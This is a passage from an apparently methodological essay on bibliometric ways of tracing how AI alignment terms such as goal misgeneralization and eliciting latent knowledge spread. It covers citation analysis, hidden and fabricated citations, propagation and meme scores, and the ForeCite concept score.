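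"Align" has also become more common in speech. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared unscripted science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. The verb's frequency rose by 37 per cent, from 18.8 to 25.6 occurrences per million words, while a set of synonyms for the words they studied showed no significant overall change. They suggest that people may be picking up language models' vocabulary. Another possible explanation for "align" is that guests on podcasts in the sample, such as *Lex Fridman* and *Machine Learning Street Talk*, talked more about aligning AI. The sample also contains more words from *Lex Fridman* after 2022 (3.6 million) than before (2.3 million).

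Word use in computer science, where most alignment papers appear, has changed more than in the other fields that Bekkerman and colleagues studied. They tested 14,484 words and found that 796 surged after 2022, 199 declined, and 71 rose and then fell. Switching from abstracts to full texts doesn't avoid the problem, because the leading surge words in arXiv papers rose by similar amounts in both between 2015 and 2025, by 128 per cent in abstracts and 131 per cent in the main text.

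These fashions can also end suddenly. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that "delve" became much rarer in arXiv abstracts soon after people pointed out in early 2024 that ChatGPT overused it, while "significant" kept rising. In Cokyasar's data, "robust" rose by 32 per cent between the first and second halves of 2025. Anyone counting that word to track research on robustness could mistake a change in writing style for a change in topic.

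Counts of a technical name such as "mesa-optimization" are much less affected, since a language model is unlikely to add it to an unrelated paper. But a model editing a paper about agents that fail in new situations might suggest "goal misgeneralization" in place of the author's wording, and the term would become more common with no change in the research. *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025) warns that words introduced in this way could lead to wrong conclusions about how scientific thinking has changed.

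Researchers could test whether language models add a term to the text they edit by adapting a method from *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). That study used ChatGPT to generate counterparts to 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020, then identified words that were more common in the generated versions. For a newly coined term, researchers could have current models edit relevant abstracts written before the term existed and count how often the models insert it.

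### Comparing the coinage with similar words

Cokyasar's method needs several years of data from before ChatGPT, which the newer alignment terms lack. ARC released its ELK report less than a year before ChatGPT, and "goal misgeneralization" came into use in 2022. These terms have no earlier trend to extend, so it is better to compare them with other terms that were about as common when the count began.

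Suppose a coinage appears in 12 papers in 2022 and 60 in 2025, a fivefold rise. Researchers compare it with 20 other technical terms from the same corpus that each appeared in 10 to 15 papers in 2022. These terms typically grew 2.5-fold, about as much as the corpus itself, but four grew at least fivefold. The coinage therefore grew faster than most of the terms, but not exceptionally fast. (These figures are invented.) Matching on frequency is important because rare terms often show huge percentage changes. For example, "delve" rose from 0.7 to 8.1 occurrences per million words in engineering abstracts, and Cokyasar declined to calculate its ratio to the trend because the frequency expected from the trend was so close to zero.

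General academic words make poor controls on their own, because language models have changed how often people use them too. Cokyasar's four control words fell by 16 per cent relative to their trend, mostly because of "moreover". *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that the trends for "moreover" and "furthermore" bent downward after 2022 in preprints on AI. In Cokyasar's engineering abstracts, however, "furthermore" rose slightly. Controls should therefore come from the same field as the coinage.

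Synonyms are risky controls. Galpin, Anderson and Juzek (2025), in *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English*, found that words with similar meanings often rose together in medical abstracts. If a coinage and its controls all rise for the same reason, comparing them will hide the rise. Technical terms on unrelated topics are safer, and some should be about as old as the coinage, since new terms grow differently from established ones.

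Researchers should choose the controls using only the early counts. They usually study a coinage because it has already become well known, so its later counts will tend to exceed those of terms chosen without knowledge of their later success. A fairer test would compare the whole group of new alignment terms from a given year, including the forgotten ones, with its controls.

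## Following citations to the founding document

Reading the papers that cite the founding document can show what people did with the idea, which counting mentions of its name does not. But citations miss some influence and exaggerate the rest.

### Collecting the citing papers

Researchers must first choose which document to trace citations to. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) uses three alternative rules. The first selects the paper that later papers containing the term cite most, and the second selects the five most cited. The third selects the earliest paper containing the term that was later cited by at least three others containing it. All three would select the wrong document for ELK if the database lacked ARC's report.

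A rule that picks a single paper also works poorly for goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* credits the term to both Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues, while *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) takes its definition from Langosco and colleagues alone. It is safer to collect citations to both the Langosco and Shah papers and count each citing paper once.

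Citation databases provide a first list of papers that cite the founding document, which researchers can extend by searching the reference lists of papers that mention the concept. The way they extract those lists can greatly affect how many references they find. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) audited the references of 50 survey papers on language models twice. The first audit used text extracted from PDFs and recovered 5,514 references from 34 papers, but none from the other 16. The second used the LaTeX source code for the papers and recovered 9,281 references from all 50. arXiv distributes this source code for many papers.

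İlter's matching rules also suit a search for one founding document. A program first looks up any DOI or arXiv identifier and compares the title registered for it with the cited title. It searches other databases only if neither identifier confirms the reference. Because arXiv's search interface returns only a paper's latest title, the program also checks the title of the first version, which matters for Langosco and colleagues' paper. Titles must be at least 85 per cent similar, and every long word must have a close match in the other title. The long-word rule keeps the program from merging papers whose titles differ in one key term. It would probably also separate the two titles of Skalse and colleagues' paper, so researchers should compare authors too. They should not require the same year, since *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* dates Langosco and colleagues' paper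 to 2022 and Nait El Barj and Sautory date it to 2023.

Many citing papers exist both as preprints and in proceedings, so their records also need merging. The date of the earliest version is usually the right one, if that version contains the citation. If the authors added the reference a year later, perhaps at a reviewer's request, the first version is not evidence of early uptake.

A self-citation comes from a paper that shares an author with the founding document. David Krueger co-wrote both Langosco and colleagues' paper and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, so the later paper's citation of Langosco and colleagues is a self-citation, but its citation of the other founding document, by Shah and colleagues, is independent. Excluding the later paper would ignore six of its authors, who had no part in the earlier work. Researchers can report the count with and without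 such papers, and say whether sharing an author with either founding document is enough to exclude a paper.

### Sorting citations by what they do

A citation count weights every citation equally. In *Citation concept analysis (CCA)*, Bornmann, Wray and Haunschild (2019) imagine two papers. Twelve other papers cite the first once each, always in a long list in the introduction, while eight discuss the second at length. The second has fewer citations but was probably more useful.

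Most citations to an alignment concept fall into five classes, and Nait El Barj and Sautory's paper contains examples of three. They trained an agent to find cheese in a maze where the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner, then tested it with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze. To stop the agent from just heading for the corner, they had GPT-4 compare pairs of its runs and trained the agent further on GPT-4's preferences. This improved the agent's performance in seven of the settings they tried and made no difference in three.

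| Class | What the citing authors do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passing mention | Cite the work in support of a general statement | Nait El Barj and Sautory cite a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, along with two other works, for growing concern about an AI catastrophe |
| Definition | Take the meaning of the term from it | Nait El Barj and Sautory restate Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization |
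| Use as a method | Reuse its experiment, measure or data | Nait El Barj and Sautory rebuild Langosco and colleagues' maze and replicate their result as a baseline |
| Extension | Develop the concept further | *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* turns the earlier case studies into a formal problem and proves theorems about it |
| Criticism | Dispute its claims or its usefulness | *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* argues that Burns and colleagues' method finds whatever feature is most prominent, which need not be knowledge |

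The hardest distinction to draw is between using a concept and extending it. A good test is whether the citing paper makes a claim about the concept that the founding document could not have supported. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* passes this test because it proves two such claims. It calls a training level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly at the right one. It proves that an agent with the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal if the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the error that training tolerates. It also proves that an agent trained to minimise its worst shortfall from the best possible reward cannot fail in this way, apart from a small error.

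Criticism is easy to miss because authors may not cite the work they criticize. Nait El Barj and Sautory write that a rigorous framework for goal misgeneralization would require carefully defining which unintended goal a system is pursuing. This could be a criticism of existing definitions, but they cite nobody for it.

A paper may cite the same work in several ways, so coders should label every citation in the text and then assign the paper the strongest class among them. Nait El Barj and Sautory's paper would be classed as "use as a method" rather than "definition". Coders should record criticism with a separate yes-or-no label, since a paper can both extend a concept and criticise it.

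### Why citations undercount a successful concept

When an idea becomes common knowledge, authors stop citing its source. Papers on general relativity, for example, rarely cite Einstein's 1915 work. The sociologist Robert Merton called this obliteration by incorporation. It is one cause of hidden citations, which are mentions of an idea without a reference to its founding document.

In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024) measured how common this is in physics. They collected the text around citations in about 700,000 arXiv papers and paired each phrase with the work cited beside it. They then sorted the pairs into topics using a topic model, an algorithm that groups items that tend to occur together. A phrase counted as a topic's catchphrase if more than 95 per cent of its occurrences belonged to that topic. A cited paper counted as foundational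 if it appeared in more than 5 per cent of the topic's pairs. "Quantum discord", a measure used in quantum physics, qualified as a catchphrase because 1,916 of its 1,919 occurrences fell into one topic. Its foundational paper, from 2001, appeared in 2,091 of that topic's 9,742 pairs, or 21 per cent.

Any paper that used a catchphrase but cited none of the topic's foundational papers then counted as a hidden citation. The algorithm identified nine out of ten of the foundational papers that specialists chose when they checked 20 topics by hand.

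The method found 343 physics topics with hidden citations. On average, foundational papers had 0.98 hidden citations for each explicit one, but the ratio varied too widely for this average to be used as a multiplier elsewhere. It reached 8.8 for the 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation, while Meng and colleagues estimate that a topic with 5,000 explicit citations has only about 1,000 hidden ones. They caution that their figures for individual papers are provisional, because the method detects hidden citations to a topic and then divides them among its foundational papers.

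The more papers mentioned a topic, the less likely each of them was to cite its source (a correlation of −0.61). The number of explicit citations was almost uncorrelated with that likelihood (0.02). Meng and colleagues infer that authors feel less need to cite a widely discussed idea. But part of the first correlation may be arithmetical. The likelihood is the number of papers that both mention the topic and cite its source, divided by the number that mention the topic, so anything that inflates mentions automatically lowers it.

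Papers that don't cite the foundational paper often cite a review or a textbook instead. For most of the topics examined in detail, around 60 per cent of hidden citations came from papers that cited another arXiv paper which did cite the foundational one. Over 20 years of a topic's life, the chance that a paper would cite the foundational paper directly fell by about 20 per cent, but the chance that it would do so either directly or through one intermediate paper rose.

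For 78.8 per cent of the 880 foundational papers, the catchphrase appears in neither the title nor the abstract. Meng and colleagues conclude that other researchers usually assign the name later, although some authors may have introduced it in the main text.

### Hidden citations in a young field

The last finding doesn't apply well to the alignment concepts discussed here, because the people who introduced them also named them. "Goal misgeneralization" is in the titles of both its founding papers, "eliciting latent knowledge" is in the title of ARC's report, and Hubinger and colleagues introduce "mesa-optimization" in their abstract. Concepts that other people named later would look more like those in physics.

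Age should also matter less so far. If the chance of citing a source falls by 20 per cent in 20 years, a concept from 2021 or 2022 has lost few citations that way. However, Meng and colleagues found many hidden citations in computer science papers on arXiv, even for the fairly new topic of deep reinforcement learning. In alignment, the larger problem is probably that papers credit a concept to the wrong source. For example, *MechELK* credits ELK to Mallen and colleagues instead of ARC. Surveys may also draw citations away from founding documents, because they offer a convenient single reference for many concepts.

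A topic model needs far more text than a young concept provides. When researchers already know the name and the founding document, they can simply subtract, as *Quantifying the Impact of Biobanks and Cohort Studies* (2024) does for collections of medical samples:

hidden citations = papers that mention the concept − papers that mention it and cite its founding document

In an invented example, 85 papers mention a concept, 75 cite its founding document, and 60 do both. The 85 − 60 = 25 papers that mention the concept without citing the document are hidden citations, or 0.33 for each explicit one. The chance that a paper mentioning the concept also cites the document is 60/85, or 71 per cent. Counting only citations would miss a quarter of the 100 papers that mention the concept or cite the document.

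Someone should then read the 25 papers. Some may use the word in another sense, as *MesaNet* does with "mesa", in which case they are not hidden citations. Others may cite a survey or a later paper that leads back to the source. The 15 papers that cite the document without using the name also need reading, because they may use a synonym or cite the work for something else.

### Why citations also overcount

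*Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (Bornmann and Leibel, 2025) defines a citation as accurate if it shows that knowledge flowed from the cited work to the citing one. The paper divides errors into noise, which is random variation in what authors choose to cite, and bias, which is a systematic tendency, such as medical researchers' tendency to favour studies with statistically significant results.

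This definition conflicts with the idea of hidden citations. If an author learns about goal misgeneralization from a survey and cites only the survey, Bornmann and Leibel would call that accurate, because the author did use the survey. Meng and colleagues would count it as credit that the founding paper lost. Both views are reasonable. Researchers should include such papers when measuring how far the idea spread, but leave them out when measuring how many people the founding document influenced directly.

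Many citations reflect little influence of any kind. The survey of academics mentioned earlier asked 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 randomly chosen citations they had made, and they reported that 54 per cent had little or no influence on them. Earlier studies reviewed by Bornmann and Leibel classed up to 50 per cent of citations as perfunctory, meaning routine and inessential, and up to 40 per cent as attempts to persuade. Most studies also find that 10 to 20 per cent of citations contain an error, such as an incorrect reference or a source that does not support the claim.

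If the survey's figure held for the 75 citing papers above, the founding document would have influenced about 35 of them. But the survey covered ordinary references, and authors who adopt a paper's central term have probably learned more from it than from most works they cite. Sorting the 75 papers into the five classes would give a better estimate.

Noise affects small counts most. If one author in ten adds or drops a reference more or less at random, the effects largely cancel out over 5,000 citations but could easily decide which of two concepts with 12 citations each appears more successful. Bias doesn't cancel out, however large the count. A concept from a famous laboratory, for example, may gain citations just because readers recognise the name.

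### Citation concept analysis

Even an accurate citation may refer to a different idea from the one under study. Hubinger and colleagues introduced several terms in one paper, so a citation to it could be about mesa-optimization, inner alignment or deceptive alignment. Researchers use citation concept analysis to try to separate these ideas. They list the concepts a work introduced, choose search terms for each, and count how often the terms occur in the sentences that cite the work.

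The method is based on a 1978 proposal by Henry Small, who found that chemists cited certain papers so consistently for one idea that the papers had become symbols of it. Bornmann and colleagues tested the method on books by Thomas Kuhn and Karl Popper. Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* introduced or popularised several concepts, including normal science, anomalies and scientific revolutions, but "paradigm" accounted for over 80 per cent of the citations that mentioned any of the listed concepts. It dominated across disciplines and over time. For Popper, the leading concept was falsification, the idea that tests can refute a theory but never prove it.

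A similar study of Hubinger and colleagues' paper could show whether people cite it mainly for mesa-optimization or for deceptive alignment. A total citation count doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

However, the search can miss important citations because it looks only at the sentence containing the reference. Nait El Barj and Sautory write that training their baseline agent "replicates the results of" Langosco and colleagues. This is one of their most substantial uses of the earlier paper, but the search would miss it because the sentence doesn't contain "goal misgeneralization". Including the sentences on either side would help, but it would also bring in terms that belong to neighbouring citations.

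### Using a language model to sort citations

Reading hundreds of citations is slow, so researchers may want a language model to do it. In *Scaling In, Not Up?*, Simons (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on a single footnote that is famously hard to classify. In the footnote, from a 1975 paper, Chubin and Moitra wrote that Price had introduced a distinction between references and citations, which was "then reiterated" by Gilbert and Woolgar. This looks like routine credit, but it might be a quiet rebuke, because Gilbert later observed that he and Woolgar had not cited Price when they drew the distinction.

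GPT-5 first classified the footnote 30 times from its text alone. It always chose the broad class "supplementary", but it put the reference to Gilbert and Woolgar in the subclass "perfunctory" 19 times and "additional information" 11 times. If a study used only the broad class, the model would appear perfectly consistent. That wouldn't show the label was accurate, because a footnote with a hidden rebuke would also get the same label every time.

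Simons then gave GPT-5 the full texts of all the papers involved and asked for five alternative readings in each of 90 runs. GPT-5 supported its 450 readings well, pointing to specific wording and sometimes comparing the documents. One reading correctly distinguished between citing Price at all and citing Price for the definition, the detail Gilbert's interpretation depends on. However, GPT-5 more often explained such clues as a way of positioning the paper or tracing a line of ideas than as a rebuke.

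The prompt affected which readings GPT-5 produced. Simons used six versions, requested intermediate steps in half of them, and added different examples to some. GPT-5 interpreted the footnote as a teaching aid eight times, always after seeing examples that mentioned references directing students to introductory material. Other examples, which mentioned citations that mute criticism, increased the number of readings in which the footnote plays down Gilbert and Woolgar's discussion. That number rose from 8 to 18 out of 75 with intermediate steps, but only from 12 to 15 without them. Some common readings, such as that the footnote heads off possible objections, varied much less.

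This affects anyone using a model to apply the coding scheme above, because the obvious way to explain the scheme is to include its examples in the prompt. Including the maze experiment, for instance, may make the model more likely to label other citations as reuse of a method. Researchers can run the model once with these examples and once with others, then read every citation whose label changed. They should also label by hand a random sample of the citations whose label stayed the same.

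One footnote, chosen for its difficulty, is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 would sort ordinary citations, and newer models may do better. But there are only 75 citing papers, so two people can read them all and use the model as a third coder.

### Fabricated references

Language models have also created a new source of error by generating references to works that don't exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against large databases. Some real references don't match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase in unmatched titles over the rate before ChatGPT. By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39 per cent of references in arXiv papers, with higher rates in computer science than in most other fields.

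Other counts have found fabricated references at conferences that publish alignment research. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed 100 fabricated references in 53 of them. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one fabricated reference at three language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

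These figures are hard to reconcile. The arXiv papers that Zhao and colleagues studied had about 30 references each, so a rate of 0.39 per cent implies roughly 12 fabricated references per 100 papers. GPTZero confirmed about two per 100 at NeurIPS. Researchers whose papers are accepted may be more careful, and GPTZero counted only references that its staff had checked individually.

The method used to detect fabrication can matter even more. İlter's first audit reported that 17 per cent of references led to no real work, and the second reported 0.14 per cent, or 13 of 9,012. Much of the original result came from identifiers and titles that the software had garbled when reading PDFs. Automatic checkers still raise many false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. The most sensitive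 checker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. At that rate, it would flag about 500 sound references along with four fabricated ones among 1,000.

For most concepts, fabricated citations should have little direct effect on the citation count. If 0.39 per cent of the 75 citations above were fabricated, that would be 0.3 of a citation. But the risk is uneven. İlter found 11 of the 13 fabrications in two of the 50 papers. When a concept has only three citations in its first year, one false citation changes the count by a third.

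Citation counts for real papers can also include fabricated references. Nine of İlter's 13 combined parts of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and two carried the real work's arXiv identifier. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, describes a reference with a genuine title and venue but entirely wrong authors. A program that matched by identifier or title would count such references as normal citations. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, by Naddaf and Quill, reports that Google Scholar alerted the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac to a new citation with an unfamiliar title, which only resembled that of one of Cabanac's preprints.

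A fabricated title can make a term seem older than it is. Tay (2025) explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that when Google Scholar can't match a reference to a document, it creates a separate record for the reference. An invented paper called "Goal Misgeneralization in Robotics", dated 2019, would then seem to predate the coinage of the term by three years. Researchers should therefore accept an early use only if they can open the document.

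Real references suggested by language models may distort citation counts more than invented ones. Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references favoured prominent authors. The people named in them had 69 per cent more publications than those named in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors, though Zhao and colleagues describe this evidence as only suggestive. If models recommend well-known alignment papers to authors who would otherwise have cited lesser-known ones, the leading concepts will gain citations without becoming more influential. Tay reports that arXiv now bans authors for a year if their papers show clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as fabricated references. The ban may reduce the number of invented works cited, but it won't stop authors from citing real papers only because a model suggested them.

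## Testing whether a term passes from cited to citing papers

Authors may cite a founding document that hardly influenced them, or use its term without citing it. Neither citations nor mentions show where an author got a term, but together they are better evidence. If a term passes from cited to citing papers, it should be much more common in papers that cite a paper containing it than in papers that don't. A word that spreads everywhere at once, as "delve" did after the release of ChatGPT, should be about equally common in both groups.

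Some authors name their source for a term. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, for example, states that it follows the terminology of Hubinger and colleagues. Most authors don't explain where they learned a term, so researchers have to infer the source from the pattern across many papers.

### The propagation score

Kuhn, Perc and Helbing (2014), in *Inheritance patterns in citation networks reveal scientific memes*, measured this pattern with four counts:

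- *a* = papers that contain the term and cite at least one paper containing it
- *b* = all papers that cite at least one paper containing the term
- *c* = papers that contain the term but cite no paper containing it
- *d* = all papers that cite no paper containing the term

propagation score = (*a* ÷ *b*) ÷ (*c* ÷ *d*)

They call *a* ÷ *b* the sticking factor and *c* ÷ *d* the sparking factor. A propagation score of 1 means that papers citing an earlier user of the term are no likelier than others to contain it. Multiplying by the term's frequency gives the meme score, which is high for terms that are both common and inherited:

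meme score = (papers containing the term ÷ all papers) × propagation score

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 papers and 100 of them contain a term. Of these 100, 80 cite a paper containing the term and 20 don't. Across the whole corpus, 400 papers cite a paper containing the term and 9,600 don't. The sticking factor is 80/400, or 0.20, and the sparking factor is 20/9,600, or about 0.002. The propagation score is the ratio of the two, 96. The meme score is the term's frequency times the propagation score, 0.01 × 96, or 0.96.

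Suppose another term also appears in 100 papers, but only four of them are among the 400 and 96 are among the 9,600. Both factors are 0.01, so the propagation score is 1. A simple count would not distinguish the two terms.

Rare terms can get very high scores by chance, so Kuhn and colleagues add a correction, δ, which they usually set to 3:

corrected propagation score = (*a* ÷ (*b* + δ)) ÷ ((*c* + δ) ÷ (*d* + δ))

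This is equivalent to adding three imaginary papers that contain every term and cite nothing, and three that contain no terms and cite everything. In the first example, the propagation score falls from 96 to about 83 and the meme score from 0.96 to 0.83. The effect is much larger for a new term. Suppose only five papers contain a term, four of them cite another paper that contains it, and 20 papers in total cite a paper that contains it. The propagation score then falls from 1,996 to 434 with δ = 3, and to 121 with δ = 10. Researchers studying a new term should therefore report the score for several values of δ.

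### How renaming lowers the score

Suppose 40 of the 80 adopters in the first example use a new name for the same idea. The old name now appears in 60 papers, 40 of which cite a paper containing it. For simplicity, the totals of 400 and 9,600 stay the same.

| Invented example | Papers with the term | Corrected propagation score | Corrected meme score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses one name | 100 | 83 | 0.83 |
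| Half the adopters use a new name | 60 | 41 | 0.25 |
| The term is spread evenly | 100 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The idea has spread just as far, but the meme score has fallen by 70 per cent. Renaming lowers the score because it reduces both the term's frequency and its sticking factor. Treating the two names as one term restores the score to 0.83.

In practice, the totals would change too, because some papers cite only authors who switched to the new name. Suppose that 100 of the 400 papers do this, and ten of them still use the old name. Those ten now appear to use it independently, and the meme score falls further, to 0.17.

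If a term began in a forum post that the corpus omits, papers that took it directly from the post also look like independent inventions. Researchers can fix this by adding the post and the citations to it. Missing reference lists are harder to repair. In *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, 60.3 per cent of the OpenAlex articles and preprints from 1945 to 2024 had no recorded references, but the share was only about 10 per cent among papers with at least five citations in their first five years. If the database lacked the references of a quarter of the 400 papers above, including 20 of the 80 adopters, the uncorrected propagation score would fall from 96 to 48.5.

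### The tests on physics papers

Kuhn and colleagues tested the meme score on almost half a million papers published by the American Physical Society between 1893 and 2009. They scored every word and phrase in the titles and abstracts. The top three were "loop quantum cosmology", "unparticle" and "sonoluminescence".

Two PhD students with physics degrees then judged the 150 highest-scoring phrases, mixed with 300 random ones that each appeared in at least 100 papers. They agreed that 81 per cent of the high-scoring phrases were important physics concepts, compared with 25 per cent of the random phrases, or 19 per cent when common phrases were more likely to be selected. The meme score also matched a list of physics terms from Wikipedia better than measures based on frequency alone or on changes in frequency over time did.

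In another test, they kept the citation network but shuffled the titles and abstracts among papers, within blocks of 1,000 consecutive papers so that the dates stayed roughly right. The number of terms with a score above zero fell from about 1.4 million to 89,356. The original scores therefore depended on which texts were linked by citations, and the shape of the network and the timing of papers could not explain them.

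These tests are good evidence that the score finds real concepts. They are weaker evidence that authors learned those concepts from the papers they cited, because shuffling the texts also mixed fields of physics. Papers on graphene mostly cite other papers on graphene, even if their authors first heard the word elsewhere.

The score also treats each string of characters as a separate term, so "black hole" ranked 8th and "black holes" 47th. A word can also score highly just because it belongs to a high-scoring phrase, as "littlest" does in "the littlest Higgs model". Kuhn and colleagues therefore ignore cases where a word appears in both the citing and cited papers only as part of the same longer phrase. The same rule would prevent "misgeneralization" from scoring highly just because "goal misgeneralization" does.

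### Inheritance or a shared interest

Researchers who study social networks have long had this problem. People tend to form ties with others who are already like them (homophily). *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two college students who become friends because both have recently been injured. The injuries also change their weight, so weight gain may seem to have spread from one friend to the other. People with ties may also share an environment that affects them both.

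Both explanations are plausible for alignment terms. Two researchers might learn about ELK from ARC's report, and the one who publishes second might cite the other's paper as related work. The propagation score would count this as inheritance. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that influence and homophily generally can't be separated without strong assumptions about how the process works or how well the data capture people's existing traits.

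Comparing papers within one field removes part of the problem. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 papers in the first example are about alignment, including all 100 that use the term, and 350 of the 500 cite a paper containing it. Among alignment papers, the sticking factor is 80/350, or 0.23, and the sparking factor is 20/150, or 0.13, so the propagation score falls from 96 to 1.7. Almost all of the original score came from comparing alignment papers with papers on unrelated subjects.

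A stricter version of the shuffling test would also help. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* describes a way of randomising citations for a different purpose. A citation can move only to another paper from the same year and the same venue or research topic, which leaves fields largely intact. If a term's propagation score is much higher in the real network than in many networks shuffled this way, shared subject matter is a less likely explanation. Shared reading could still explain the difference, since everyone working on a narrow topic may follow the same forum.

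### The concept score

The propagation score counts a citation to any paper containing the term. For example, *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* builds mainly on other recent papers about transformers, and citing them is enough to count as inheritance. The concept score is narrower and measures how much the papers using a term concentrate their citations on a single source.

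King, Downey and Weld (2020), in *High-Precision Extraction of Emerging Concepts from Scientific Literature*, introduced the score under the name ForeCite. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* gives it as

ForeCite(*G*ₜ) = max log(*f*ₜᵖ + 1) × *f*ₜᵖ ÷ *f*ₜ, taken over all papers *p* in *G*ₜ

where *G*ₜ is the citation network of all papers containing term *t*, *f*ₜᵖ is the number of papers that contain *t* and cite paper *p*, and *f*ₜ is the total number of papers containing *t*. The fraction is the share of papers using the term that cite *p*. The logarithm gives more weight to sources with many such citations. King and colleagues counted only papers later than *p* and scored only papers with at least three citations.

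They illustrate the difference with two terms. In the network for "BERT", the name of a language model, 603 of 678 papers cite the same source. For "unseen class", a general machine learning phrase, only 113 of 415 do. With natural logarithms, these figures give scores of about 5.7 and 1.3.

In a test on about 203,000 arXiv papers, King and colleagues judged 99 per cent of a sample from the 1,000 highest-scoring phrases to be real concepts, compared with 86 per cent for the best earlier method. For 95 of the top 100 phrases, the paper with the most concentrated citations had introduced the concept. However, they could not measure recall, so a low score is not evidence that a term does not name a concept.

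*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* applies the score to 1,665,729 terms from abstracts. Of these, 362,282 count as concepts at a threshold of 0.5, but only 19,193 do at a threshold of 2. The analysis covers only one- and two-word terms that appear in at least ten of the abstracts, so it could include "goal misgeneralization" but not "eliciting latent knowledge."

A term coined on a forum can score poorly even if everyone credits the right source, because the formula considers only papers in the corpus. In each of these invented cases, 100 papers use a term and 60 of them cite where it came from:

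| Where the 60 citations go | Citations to the top source in the corpus | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| A founding document in the corpus | 60 | 2.47 |
| A forum post missing from the corpus | 25, to a later paper | 0.81 |
| Two founding documents, 30 each | 30 | 1.03 |

In the second case, the score is lower and the later paper gets credit for introducing the term. A high score for a term from a forum could therefore mean that the corpus includes the founding post, or that a later paper has become the standard reference. Researchers have to open the top source to find out which. For ELK, that source might be the paper by Burns and colleagues or the one by Mallen and colleagues. The problem also occurs without forums, as with the mathematical term "quasimap", where the highest-scoring source is not the earliest paper that the same study identifies.

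A low score is harder to interpret because the founding post may be missing from the corpus, authors may use the term without citing anyone, or they may divide their citations among several sources, as they can with goal misgeneralization. Adding the post and merging joint founding documents would rule out two of these explanations. New terms also score lower for the same share of citing papers, because fewer papers use them. If six of the ten papers that use a term cite its source, the score is 1.17, less than half the score for 60 out of 100.

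An older measure that King and colleagues used for comparison may suit forum terms better. It is based on how often papers containing a term cite one another, so the term doesn't need a single source. Its top five terms included "adversarial example", whereas ForeCite's were all named methods or models, such as "DeepWalk" and "BERT". Many terms coined in alignment are more like "adversarial example" because they name problems.

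### Do terms spread faster from Big Tech papers?

In *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023) used these methods to study how ideas spread from large technology companies. They argued that earlier studies of company influence had measured how common ideas were but not whether they spread, because none had linked the content of papers to citations.

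They began with 557,681 articles on AI and kept the 166,455 that had citation data and known affiliations. They then scored the noun phrases in the abstracts and selected 251 that appeared at least 20 times and had a meme score above 0.25. About 80 per cent of these were meaningful. The rest included "paper" and "results", partly because the researchers had left out the correction term to keep the method simple.

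To compare sources, they calculated a separate sticking factor for each group of authors:

conditioned sticking factor = papers that contain the term and cite a paper from the group containing it ÷ all papers that cite a paper from the group containing it

If 50 papers cite a Big Tech paper containing "fairness" and 10 of them use the word, the factor for Big Tech is 0.20. Araújo and Fontainha (2017) took a similar approach in *Big Missing Data* and found that terms in 29,555 papers on high-energy physics spread the same way whether the author was male or female.

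Across all terms, Giziński and colleagues found no significant difference in sticking factors between papers written only by academics and those written only by Big Tech researchers. But when they compared the same terms across groups, Big Tech had higher sticking factors than any other group. The second comparison is more informative because the first mixes differences between authors with differences between the terms they use. Giziński and colleagues concluded that the idea of Big Tech dominating AI research is too simple.

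The Big Tech advantage may partly reflect small numbers. Almost 98 per cent of the papers came only from academia, and about 0.5 per cent only from Big Tech. The comparison across all terms excluded sticking factors of zero, which raises the average for small groups. Suppose one in ten citing papers repeats a term, whoever wrote the cited paper. If only three papers cite a Big Tech paper containing the term, there is a 73 per cent chance that none repeats it, and the comparison would exclude that zero. Any sticking factor it kept would be at least one third. If the comparison of matching terms also excluded zeros, this could explain some of Big Tech's lead. Also, a paper that cites both a Big Tech paper and an academic paper containing the term counts for both groups, so the measure can't show which one its authors learned the term from.

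The data are poorly suited to studying alignment terms. They end in 2020, before ELK and goal misgeneralization were named. Giziński and colleagues also removed 138,878 articles without a DOI, which probably excluded many NeurIPS and ICLR papers. They acknowledge that they did not merge synonyms and that standard databases omit the web publications of organizations such as Anthropic.

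## Mapping which terms and researchers appear together

The propagation score measures whether a term passes from cited to citing papers, but not what authors use it to discuss. Researchers can find that out by recording which other terms occur in the same papers and drawing the result as a network, called a co-word map. A similar map of co-authors shows whether the people using a term already worked together.

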